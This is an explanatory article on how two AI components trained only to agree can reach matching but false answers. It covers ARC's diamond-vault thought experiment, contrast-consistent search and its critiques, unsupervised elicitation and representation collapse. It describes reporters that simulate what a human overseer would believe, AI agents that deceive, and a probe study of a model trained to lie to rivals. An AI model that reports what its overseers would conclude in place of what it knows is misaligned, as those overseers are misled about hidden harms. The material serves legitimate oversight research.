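# Degenerate agreement between two learned components trained to be consistent

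## Two components, one input, and a reward for agreeing

Degenerate agreement is a training failure that can occur when developers teach two parts of an AI system to match. Both parts receive the same input, training rewards them for giving the same answer about it, and they learn to give matching answers that are not true. The failure matters because a match looks like confirmation. Matching accounts from two witnesses are much weaker evidence if the witnesses rehearsed together than if they never met, and joint training is more like rehearsal.

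### Activations and losses

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer passes the next a long list of numbers, called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, compares activations to neural activity in the brain because they carry the content of the processing and people cannot easily read them.

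Training adjusts the network's parameters, the internal settings that determine what it computes. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. An algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Usually the loss compares each output with a label, a correct answer that comes from a person or a record.

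A consistency loss does without the label. It is a penalty that grows with the difference between two outputs on the same input. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general form for a single model that developers query in two ways:

L = average over x, τ₁, τ₂ of d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) )

Here x is the input, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it or of sampling an answer, f is whatever the developer chooses to compare (such as an answer or a set of activations), and d measures the distance between the two results. These choices determine what kind of agreement the training enforces. With two separate components f and g, the formula becomes the average of d(f(x), g(x)), which, like the first formula, doesn't include the correct answer.

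Suppose two components each estimate the probability that a diamond is in a room. One gives 0.9 and the other 0.4, and the consistency loss is the squared difference, 0.25. Training on a label of 1, meaning the diamond is there, would push both estimates up. If the consistency loss is the only loss, training pushes the higher estimate down and the lower one up, and they meet at 0.65 if they move at the same rate. The loss is then zero whether or not the diamond is there.

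### The vault

The diamond example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems safe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical vault full of sensors and machinery for stopping robbers. The machinery is too complicated for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates it. The system's core is a network that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. The system searches many candidate sequences for one whose predicted footage looks good to people, then executes it.

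However, the predicted footage can show the same safe diamond whether a plan stops the robber, leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal, or ends with a tampered camera. To predict the footage correctly in the last two cases, the network must somewhere have taken the swap or the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues write that the model "knows" about it, with the word in quotation marks, and they don't define it formally. One of their informal criteria is that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact in question and that the network predicts better because of it.

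A detector is a component like this one, whose internal state carries the information about the input. (ARC calls it the predictor.) The reporter answers people's questions about the input by reading the detector's internal state. In ARC's design, it is a second output branch, or "head", on the same network. The two heads share all the computation that works out what is happening in the vault. One then produces the footage, and the other answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The question is deliberately mundane, so an owner who gets a reliable "no" can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

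An honest reporter, which ARC calls the direct translator, translates what the detector represents into human language. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the detector's state might record what is at every point in space, while people think in coarser terms such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The honest reporter would then search those points for the diamond and give the human category that fits its location.

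The alternative is a human simulator, a reporter that takes only the footage and the actions from the detector and answers with what a person would conclude from them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which describes a contest for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), compares the two reporters in two imagined worlds. In one, the diamond is safe. In the other, a thief has hacked the camera and taken it, but the footage is identical. Asked whether the diamond is safe, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. On easy footage, where a person can see what happened, the two reporters give the same answers, so human labels fit the simulator as well as they fit the direct translator.

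"Honest" here has the narrow technical sense used in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes it from "truthful". A truthful answer gives the actual value of the thing asked about, while an honest answer gives the value that is most probable according to the system's own model of the world, given what it observes. So if the thief's trick also fools the detector, an honest reporter will say that the diamond is there, and the two will agree on a falsehood. The paper also broadens the idea of the human simulator to an "evaluation simulator", which reproduces the best guess of whatever mechanism marks the answers, whether or not that is a person.

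### Why reward agreement at all

The obvious way to get an honest reporter, labelling a great deal of footage and penalising wrong answers, is feasible only for simple plans, where people can watch the video and say what happened. For the plans that matter most, Christiano and colleagues point out that human evaluators would often answer incorrectly, which leaves no way to generate reliable training data. More cameras would help up to a point, but the researchers worry that a sophisticated enough plan might get past all of them, and that an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect against the vault's own security system is in an unstable position anyway.

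Friedl and colleagues describe the general obstacle by distinguishing facts that developers can observe from latent facts, which they cannot access directly. Feedback during training cannot depend directly on a latent fact. Giving people more data does not always solve this problem. In one example, a human and an AI system receive exactly the same camera picture and laser-ranging measurements from a drone. The human cannot interpret the laser points, so the AI system may have much better estimates of the shape and distance of the objects around the drone. In another example, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect. The labels may be flawless on ordinary code but wrong on code that somebody has seeded with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

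Language models already show a version of the problem. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, cite earlier work in which models imitated the mistakes in human labels or generated false claims that people would rate highly. They warn that the problem may get worse as models move into domains where human feedback is less reliable.

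Training for agreement needs no labels, because a developer can compare two outputs on any input, including footage that nobody can interpret. Africa and Mani say consistency training in general is attractive because it is simple, it scales, and it uses the model's own outputs in place of human-written targets. They consider some very common practices closely related, including sampling several answers and training on the best-scoring one, and they find these practices in the training pipelines of Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5. They say developers often treat consistency as harmless unless there is evidence to the contrary, and they object that a model can be consistently wrong as easily as consistently right.

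The approach can work well. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a frontier model at the time, whose training used no human labels. The method looks for a set of labels in which each one is predictable from the others and none contradicts another. On average the assistant scored about as well as a counterpart trained on production-grade human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower ones on maths and code. It is less clear how far this result carries over to questions that people cannot check. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test sets make such methods look better than they are, because truth tends to be the most conspicuous feature, correct and incorrect items are balanced in number, and every item has a definite answer. They built datasets that lacked one or another of these properties, and no technique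 they tried did reliably well on any of the three challenges.

### Four arrangements

Four arrangements of the pair recur in research. In the first, two answering heads share one world model. One head is meant to give the true answer and the other to predict what a person would say, and training penalises any difference between them. In the second, a reporter reads a detector, as in the vault, and training favours answers that fit the detector's predictions. The third pairs a describer with a reconstructor. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to put activations into words and another copy to rebuild the activations from the words alone. In the fourth, twin networks with shared parameters process two randomly altered versions of one image. *Exploring Simple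 Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) trains such networks without labels to produce outputs as similar as possible.

The describer and reconstructor are the clearest example of why anybody would add a second component. Nobody knows in advance what a given activation encodes, so nobody can mark a description of it as right or wrong. Anthropic instead scores the description by how well the activation can be recovered from it. The describer turns the activation into text, the reconstructor turns the text back into numbers, and the loss is the squared distance between those numbers and the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this objective does not require the text to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to what the activation contains. They rely on other parts of the training to keep the text interpretable.

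### When agreement is degenerate

Degenerate agreement is a low consistency loss that two components reach without their outputs being true of the input. Twin networks output lists of numbers, which are not claims, so for them "true" loosely means that the numbers carry information about what is in the image. For a reporter, "true" has its everyday meaning, so a report that the diamond is on the pedestal is true only if the diamond is there.

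Agreement can also be sound on some inputs and degenerate on others. A human simulator gives true answers wherever a person would reach the right conclusion, and false ones only on footage that would fool a person.

Ordinary error shows up in the loss. If the detector represents an empty pedestal and the reporter answers that the diamond is there, a penalty that compares the two will rise. If a label exists and the answer doesn't match it, the ordinary loss rises. In both cases the developer can see a problem, and gradient descent has a loss to reduce. In degenerate agreement, however, the loss is already low, so training has nothing left to correct, and a developer who watches only the consistency loss will conclude that things are going well.

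Degenerate agreement also doesn't require lying, because two components can produce matching false answers without any intent to deceive. Gradient descent reduces the consistency loss, and two components that answer "yes" to every question have a very low loss. Friedl and colleagues note that AI agents may have incentives to deceive people in pursuit of their goals, and that otherwise benign systems may also fail to carry honest behaviour over to new situations. A system with deceptive aims could produce matching falsehoods with the same consistency loss, so matching falsehoods are poor evidence of intent. One advantage of ARC's question, whether the diamond is in the room, is that its answer doesn't depend on what the AI system is "trying" to do.

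Degenerate agreement takes four forms:

- Collapse: the outputs no longer vary with the input, or vary far less than the input does, as when both components answer "yes" whatever the footage.
- Shared error: both components make the same mistake on the same inputs, so that comparing them does not reveal it.
- Private convention: one component uses words or signals that its trained partner can decode but whose ordinary meaning is false or empty.
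- Human simulation: the reporter answers with what a person looking at the observations would conclude, including where that person would be wrong.

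## Why agreement leaves the truth open

Let f(x) be the detector's output on scene x and g(x) the reporter's answer. The consistency loss is the average distance between the two, so it is zero whenever f = g, even if the answers are wrong. With 100 scenes and two possible answers for each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) possible sets of answers. Two components that agree on any of these sets have a loss of zero, but only one set is correct for every scene.

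The loss doesn't depend on what the words mean, either. Swapping "safe" and "stolen" in both trained components' outputs leaves them agreeing and disagreeing on the same scenes, so the loss stays the same. With probabilities, the swap turns a into 1 − a and b into 1 − b, and the squared difference is still (a − b)². The estimates of 0.9 and 0.4 from the earlier example have a loss of 0.25, and so do 0.1 and 0.6. The loss therefore doesn't steer gradient descent toward either version. Which one it reaches depends on the network's structure, its starting parameters and any other training it receives.

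### One hundred scenes

Suppose the vault's archive holds 100 scenes. The diamond is safe in 70 of them. In another 20 a thief takes it in full view of the camera, and 5 of those thefts happen at night. In the last 10, all by day, the thief tampers with the camera first, so that the footage goes on showing a diamond on its pedestal. For each scene both components give one word, "safe" or "stolen". (A real detector's state is a long list of numbers, so assume that it has an output that turns the list into a verdict.) Here are five pairs:

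| How both components answer | Scenes on which they agree | True answers, read as English |
|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 100 | 70 |
| Correctly, except that they miss thefts at night | 100 | 95 |
| Correctly, but with "safe" and "stolen" exchanged | 100 | 0 |
| As a person watching the footage would | 100 | 90 |
| Honestly | 100 | 100 |

All five have a consistency loss of zero. The honest pair gets 100 only because the example assumes that the tampering doesn't fool the detector.

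The last column is a poor guide to how useful each pair would be. The pair that always answers "safe" is right 70 times, but the owner could have predicted its answers without watching anything. The pair with the exchanged words is never right, yet an owner who found out about the exchange could recover all 100 facts by swapping the words back. The human simulators are wrong only on the ten tampered scenes, but those are the ones where the owner needs help.

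### Labels as an anchor

People can correctly judge 90 of the scenes from the footage, including the 70 in which the diamond is safe and the 20 visible thefts. If a developer labels those scenes and adds an ordinary loss for wrong answers, the pair that always answers "safe" gets 20 wrong, the pair that misses night thefts gets 5 wrong, and the pair that swaps the two words gets all 90 wrong. The human simulators and the honest pair make no mistakes. If the labelled set contains no night scenes, the pair that misses night thefts also makes no mistakes.

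Which scenes are labeled matters more here than how many. Seventy labels on scenes where the diamond is safe would expose only the exchanged words. A single correct label on a visible night theft would expose three of the five pairs, as many as all 90 labels do. But no label on the 90 scenes can separate the human simulators from the honest pair, because the two pairs answer every scene identically.

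The example also makes the developer's task easier by assuming they know to leave the ten tampered scenes unlabelled, even though those scenes look safe on camera. Someone who labelled the whole archive from the footage would mark them "safe", and the honest pair would then appear to make ten errors while the human simulators appeared to make none.

Labels of this kind are an anchor, meaning information from outside the pair that can distinguish between solutions the pair could agree on. An independently trained evaluator could also serve as an anchor. An anchor can distinguish between two solutions only if they differ somewhere that it covers. If 90 of 100 scenes are labelled, there are still 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to answer the other 10, and a pair that agrees on any of them has a perfect score on both losses.

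An experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how badly an anchor can fail when it covers the wrong cases. The experiment uses probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations without changing the network. The model is supposed to answer truthfully when it deals with an ally and give the opposite of the truth when it deals with a rival. On the ally cases, the labels for "what is true" and "what the model is supposed to answer" are identical, so a probe that fits one set fits the other. The experiment scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1 and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

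A probe trained only on ally cases scored 0.006 on rival cases held back for testing. It had learned the prescribed answer. A probe also trained on rival cases, with truth labels, scored 1.000 in all three training runs. The second probe had 700 examples and the first had roughly 350, but a shortage of data would pull a score toward 0.5 rather than zero.

### Contrast-consistent search

So far the answers could have been any two words, but statements also have logical relations to one another. For example, "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault" can't both be true. A consistency loss that uses such relations might pick out the truth without an anchor. Burns, Ye and colleagues tested this idea in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), using a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). The work is several years old and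 used models that are small by current standards, but CCS remains the best-studied case of a consistency loss aimed at truth.

CCS starts from a list of yes-or-no questions without answers. It turns each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" (call it x⁺) and one ending in "No" (x⁻). A language model reads both, and CCS records its activations. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is just the final word, so CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts. It then trains a probe that takes a weighted sum of the activations and squeezes it into a number p between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. The loss for each question has two terms:

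consistency = [ p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)) ]²

confidence = [ the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) ]²

The consistency term fits the general formula because it is the squared distance between two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes, p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). Like any such loss, it has a useless solution. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text has a consistency term of (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0.

Burns and colleagues added the confidence term to rule this out. For the probe that always outputs 0.5, the term and the total are both 0.5² = 0.25. A probe that gives 0.95 to one text and 0.05 to its opposite has a total of 0.0025. The constant output with the lowest total is 0.4, which gives 0.04 for consistency and 0.16 for confidence, or 0.20 altogether. The confidence term wouldn't work alone either, because a probe could make it zero by outputting 0 for both texts, though the consistency term would then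 be 1.

That rules out a probe that is always undecided, but a probe that answers "yes" to every question, with p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 throughout, still has a loss of zero. This is the same failure as the vault's always-"safe" pair. Subtracting the averages prevents it. Afterwards the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts have the same average activation, so a weighted sum has the same average over both groups and can't be above the threshold for every "Yes" text and below it for every "No" text. CCS therefore avoids the simplest kind of collapse through its data preparation rather than its loss.

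Burns and colleagues ran CCS on six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering questions about a passage. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and setting the threshold so that half the answers fell on each side. These averages exclude one model that had trained on nine of the ten datasets. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%.

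In another test, Burns and colleagues put absurd questions and answers before the real question, such as a claim that Americans live for ten years. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when the model was asked directly, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS looks like the honest reporter that ARC was after in this case, but most of the other models barely reacted to the absurd text. Correct answers in the same position also had similar effects, so the drop may come from the strangeness of the input rather than a tendency to copy falsehoods.

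CCS has the same problem as the exchange of "safe" and "stolen", because its loss sorts texts into two groups without determining which group is the true one. For the evaluation, Burns and colleagues used labels to choose the assignment with the higher accuracy. They also described a method that needs no labels. If two statements land in different groups, one is true and the other false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must be false, and the group it lands in is the false one. This works in principle because "and" behaves like "or" when true and false are swapped everywhere. However, the method relies on the model to represent joined statements correctly. It also couldn't detect a human simulator, since a mistaken person's beliefs can be consistent with the rules for "and".

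### Any yes-or-no feature reaches the minimum

Burns and colleagues had justified CCS by arguing that few features in a language model besides truth would satisfy its consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this argument cannot rest on the loss itself. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could be "the answer is yes", but it could also be "the question mentions a dog" or the result of a coin toss. Define a probe by

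p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The consistency term is then [ h − (1 − (1 − h)) ]² = [ h − h ]² = 0. The confidence term is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, one of which is always 0, so this term is 0 too. The total is therefore 0, the lowest possible value, and the probe's answers are exactly h.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing p by 1 − p for both texts of each question in the set leaves the loss unchanged. For instance, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term is 0.01 in both cases. To make this exact, Farquhar and colleagues first corrected the confidence term, which in its original form rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Unlike exchanging "safe" and "stolen" throughout the vault, this exchange can be made question by question, so a single low-loss probe can be turned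 into one that gives any pattern of answers with the same loss.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these theorems show only that the unwanted probes exist in principle. They don't show that a weighted sum of activations can express the probes, or that training would find them. Both depend on the model, the wording of the prompt and the training procedure. Their objection is that nobody has a principled reason to expect these factors to favour truth.

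Their experiments tested what training finds in practice. They prompted Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to say whether movie reviews were positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of the prompt for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half, and trained each probe from 50 random starting points. Without the extra words, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well. With them, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and a substantial number of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. The activations still contained the information about the reviews, but it was no longer the most prominent difference.

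Because no real dataset ends half its questions in "Banana", Farquhar and colleagues next tested the effect of adding a character's opinion to the prompt. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen opinion as her view of the review. The probes mostly predicted Alice's view and did badly at classifying the review itself. In a subtler version, the prompt gave no opinion on the question at hand and showed only that Alice, an anti-capitalist, answers wrongly whenever the topic of a text is a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting parameters.

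The opinion experiments resemble the vault's human simulator, because the probe's output reflects what somebody would think rather than what is true. This reading is open to doubt because, as the paper notes, a probe could get the same result with the explicit opinion by checking whether the word in Alice's view matches the word at the end of the prompt. The effect also varied between models. One statement of Alice's opinion was enough for Chinchilla, while the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL needed about five, and its accuracy on company texts stayed high.

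### Why the method often worked anyway

If the CCS loss permits any feature, the method's 71.2% accuracy across many datasets needs an explanation. The best defence of CCS is that truth is often prominent in language models. Burns and colleagues found that a probe trained only on product reviews averaged 71.8% on other tasks, including tasks with different answer words. A probe that had learned a quirk of product reviews shouldn't transfer so well. They also found that CCS could sometimes do well with a single pair of texts.

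But if this defence is right, the success comes mostly from the data. The two texts differ only in the final answer, so once the effect of the answer word is removed, the largest remaining difference may well be whether the text is true. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, scored 70.1% on the same differences without any explicit consistency loss. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would, and concluded that the consistency condition contributed little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, but that the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

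In a separate reply, Burns argued that only a few features will behave like truth, so researchers could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. They expect methods that add more logical conditions to have the same problem. The vault's owner would have this problem as soon as the model represented both where the diamond is and where the night guard thinks it is.

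### Adding more kinds of consistency

Researchers at EleutherAI tried adding conditions. Their method, VINC-S, described in a 2024 post, looks for a direction in the activations that satisfies up to four requirements. Scores along it should vary a lot between statements, a statement and its negation should have opposite scores, and paraphrases should have nearly the same score. Where labels exist, true and false statements should also have scores that are far apart, so the method doesn't rely on consistency alone. The researchers weight each requirement by importance, then use standard linear algebra to find the best direction without iterative training.

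The post also shows that PCA on contrast pairs rewards a form of negation consistency. For two quantities A and B, the variance of A − B equals the variance of A plus the variance of B minus twice their covariance, so a direction with a large variance of differences is one where a statement tends to score high when its negation scores low.

The test used twelve models trained to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" did. The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and evaluated them on Bob's harder ones. The best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for labels alone and 0.611 for the PCA-style mix of variance and negation consistency. Averaged over all layers, the negation-consistency term lowered performance, and paraphrases helped slightly if at all. EleutherAI's researchers call the empirical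 side of the project "largely unsuccessful". They also caution that the probes' training texts differed in format from the models' training texts, so the test may understate what the method can do.

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) had much better results. It is the method behind the Claude-based assistant that trained without human labels, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* sets out how it works. Rather than fit a probe, ICM searches for a complete set of labels for a dataset D and scores each candidate set by

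U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures mutual predictability. The language model assigns a probability to each example's label given all the other labelled examples, and P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" both being labelled true. The number α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

Mutual predictability has its own degenerate solution. If every label is "true", the model can easily predict a missing one. In an invented example, 100 statements form 50 contradictory pairs, and the model gives each missing label a probability of 0.99 when all the labels are "true" but only 0.8 when they are correct. P(D) is then about −1 for the uniform labels and about −22 for the correct ones. With α = 50, the starting value in the experiments, the uniform labels lose 50 points for predictability and 100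 for contradictions (the formula counts each pair twice), while the correct labels lose more than 1,100 for predictability. The uniform labels therefore score much higher, despite the penalty for contradictions.

In practice, searching for the highest score still left many contradictions, so ICM repairs them as it goes. It starts with about eight random labels, then adds one example at a time with the label the model rates most likely. If the new label contradicts an old one, ICM tries the logically possible combinations and keeps the best-scoring one. It accepts any change that raises the score and, occasionally, early on, one that lowers it, so that the search doesn't get stuck. Without the logical checks, nearly every run on Alpaca, a dataset that compares chatbot replies, ended with the same label on every example. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that play on common misconceptions,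 this was rare and accuracy fell only moderately.

With the checks in place, a model trained on ICM's labels scored 90.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 92.0% for one trained on the correct labels. On grading school maths solutions, the scores were 77.0% and 78.1%. On Alpaca, ICM's labels did better than human annotators' labels, 68.0% to 65.5%. The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant here because labels that followed popular belief would also have been coherent, but often wrong on those questions.

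Correct labels and their opposites both pass every logical check, because "A is better than B" still contradicts "B is better than A" after "true" and "false" are swapped throughout a set of comparisons. Logic therefore can't explain why the correct labels won. The pretrained model favours them because, having learned from human writing, it already gives "honesty is more harmless than lying" a higher probability of being true than its opposite. In effect, this earlier training ties the labels to whichever concept is most natural for the model in that task. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tests what happens when that is the wrong concept. It defines the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, without telling the model, and ICM does no better than guessing.

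### Stress tests in 2026

ICM takes a lot of compute to run, so follow-up work has looked for simpler substitutes. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried several on the same datasets. One was bootstrapped prompting, in which a model labels some examples, then repeatedly relabels them using its previous labels as a guide. According to Canavan and colleagues, its labels were about as accurate as ICM's and took much less compute. They used it in place of ICM when they built their harder datasets, so their results are only indirect evidence about ICM, though they tested CCS and PCA directly.

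One of their experiments repeated the planted-opinion test on maths problems with a wider range of methods. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. Accuracy fell more when the feature was presumably more prominent to the model, as Farquhar and colleagues would have predicted.

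In another experiment, the competing feature was already in the data and did not have to be planted. The data were public political statements, each with a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked for factual correctness, the answers of almost every method matched political leaning better than correctness. The exceptions were ensembles that pooled many PCA probes. A developer without labels would have had no sign that the answers matched the wrong feature.

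The remaining tests are more like the vault case, where most footage shows no theft. Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods could pick out malicious computer commands after training on data that was 99% or 100% harmless. None of the methods trained on those data exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained on labelled examples of a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. When the researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident on the value judgements as on the maths.

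They also trained a probe on the CCS loss and labels from the easy task together, much as the vault's developer might add labels for the scenes that people can judge. This sometimes helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues worry most about uses such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. There would be no correct labels to check against, so a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

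## Both components give a constant answer

The vault pair that answers "safe" to all 100 scenes has collapsed. Researchers understand this form of degenerate agreement better than the others because for years it hindered efforts to train image networks without labels.

### Complete and partial collapse

In complete collapse, a component outputs nearly the same list of numbers for every input. In partial collapse, or dimensional collapse, the lists still vary, but only along a few directions. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes the two in roughly this way. For example, if a component has 64 outputs and the last 63 are fixed multiples of the first, its lists all lie on one line, and each carries only one number's worth of information about the scene.

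To test for complete collapse, a developer runs the component on a batch of varied inputs and computes the variance of each output. If every variance is close to zero, the collapse is complete. This test doesn't detect partial collapse, because all 64 outputs in the example can have large variances. To detect that, the developer needs the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of outputs varies together. The matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in which the outputs vary. It is 0 in complete collapse, 1 in the example and 64 if no output is redundant.

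A little noise is enough to give the matrix full rank, so researchers often use a softer count. De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, measure the effective rank. They take the batch's singular values, which describe its size along each of its main directions, and divide each by the total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. Then

effective rank = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

Two equal shares give 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

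Whether the developer sees a collapse also depends on which layer they measure. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) illustrates networks whose final outputs have partially collapsed although an earlier layer has not. Similarly, a reporter could always answer "safe" even though earlier activations still distinguish thefts from quiet nights.

### Why training shrinks both outputs

Collapse has a low loss, but that alone doesn't explain why gradient descent would end up there. The simplest possible pair shows why. Both components measure one quantity s, say the brightness of the pedestal, and each measurement has its own noise:

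x = s + e and x′ = s + e′

Each component multiplies its measurement by a single adjustable parameter, so f = ax and g = bx′. Let s have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let the two noises have an average of 0 and a variance of 0.1, independent of s and of each other. The difference between the outputs is (a − b)s + ae − be′. When we square this and average over many scenes, the cross terms vanish because the three quantities are independent, which leaves

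average of (ax − bx′)² = (a − b)² + 0.1(a² + b²)

The first term penalizes differences in how the two components treat the shared signal. The second comes from noise that the components don't share, and it can be reduced only by making a and b smaller.

If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the loss is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. Moving both parameters to 0.75 eliminates the first term and reduces the loss to 0.1125. Halving both to 0.375 reduces it to 0.028. The loss is zero at a = b = 0, where both components output zero whatever the pedestal looks like.

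Gradient descent follows the same route. The slope of the loss is 2(a − b) + 0.2a for a and −2(a − b) + 0.2b for b. If each step changes a parameter by a tenth of its slope, the gap between a and b shrinks by 42% per step, but their sum shrinks by only 2%. The components therefore agree quickly, and then both parameters shrink slowly toward zero, reaching about 0.61 after 10 steps, 0.10 after 100 and 0.013 after 200.

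Without noise, every pair with a = b would have a loss of zero, and training would stop wherever the two parameters met. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, proved a more general result for linear networks, which multiply their input by matrices. When training updates both sides of a twin network, noise between the two views shrinks the parameters to zero. Weight decay, a standard technique that pulls all parameters toward zero, has the same effect. Their proof needs technical assumptions that are hard to guarantee in practice, but Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, later proved the result without them.

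In the toy pair, a tiny output is still informative until a reaches zero or rounding errors swamp it. The ratio of signal to noise in ax is the same at a = 0.01 as at a = 1, so the output can be multiplied back up. Many real networks also rescale their outputs to a fixed length, which cancels any shrinking. But a network with many outputs can still remove the noise from the comparison by making every output list point in the same direction, and rescaling doesn't bring back the information lost that way.

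Collapse of the whole pair is a danger of joint training, and the outcome changes if only one component is trained. If b is fixed at 1, the loss is lowest at a = 1/1.1, about 0.91, where f still follows the pedestal. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) describes a system that relies on this. Its target network is frozen, so the targets cannot collapse, and a loss that contrasts different examples penalises a constant prediction. A vault developer could similarly freeze the detector before training the reporter.

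### Twin networks with and without a stop-gradient

The clearest experiment is from 2020. Chen and He trained their twin network, SimSiam, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. After both altered versions of a photograph have gone through the shared encoder, a small extra network, the predictor, transforms one of the two outputs, and the loss rewards it for pointing in the same direction as the other. A stop-gradient makes gradient descent treat that other output as a constant. Each comparison can therefore move the prediction toward the target, but it can't move the target toward the prediction. (The two versions swap roles, so each serves as the target once.)

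Chen and He then removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else. The loss quickly reached −1, its lowest possible value, and the spread of each output fell to zero. With the stop-gradient, the spread stayed near 1/√d (about 0.022 for d = 2,048), the value expected for outputs scattered evenly in all directions. Although the loss was lower without the stop-gradient, a simple classifier trained on those outputs reached only 0.1% accuracy, which is chance for 1,000 categories, compared with 67.7% with the stop-gradient.

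Diagnosing collapse requires both a loss at its minimum and outputs with no spread. Chance accuracy isn't sufficient evidence, as Chen and He point out, because a network whose training diverges can score just as badly. When they froze the predictor at its random starting values, accuracy was 1.5%, but the loss stayed high, so the two sides weren't agreeing.

Removing the predictor while keeping the stop-gradient also caused collapse. The toy pair explains this. Twin networks share their parameters, so b = a. If we treat b as a constant, the slope for a is 2(a − b) + 0.2a, which comes to 0.2a, and a still shrinks. Now add a predictor that multiplies one side by p. The prediction is pax and the fixed target is ax′. Taking half the squared difference as the loss, gradient descent changes the parameters at these rates:

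a changes at the rate pa(1 − 1.1p)

p changes at the rate a²(1 − 1.1p)

Both rates are positive while p is between 0 and 0.91. A value of p in this range makes the predictions too small, and training can't lower the target to match them, so it raises both p and a. The growth stops when p reaches 0.91, the best value for predicting one noisy measurement from the other. Tian and colleagues show that a² − p² stays constant during training if both parameters learn equally fast and there is no weight decay. A pair that starts at a = 0.2 and p = 0.1 therefore ends with a near 0.93.

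Escape from collapse isn't guaranteed. Weight decay gradually ties the size of a to that of p, and the formula then gives a threshold for p. With a weight decay of 0.04, a predictor below about 0.042 shrinks to zero, and so does the encoder, while a predictor above that settles near 0.87. If weight decay exceeds 0.227, collapse is unavoidable.

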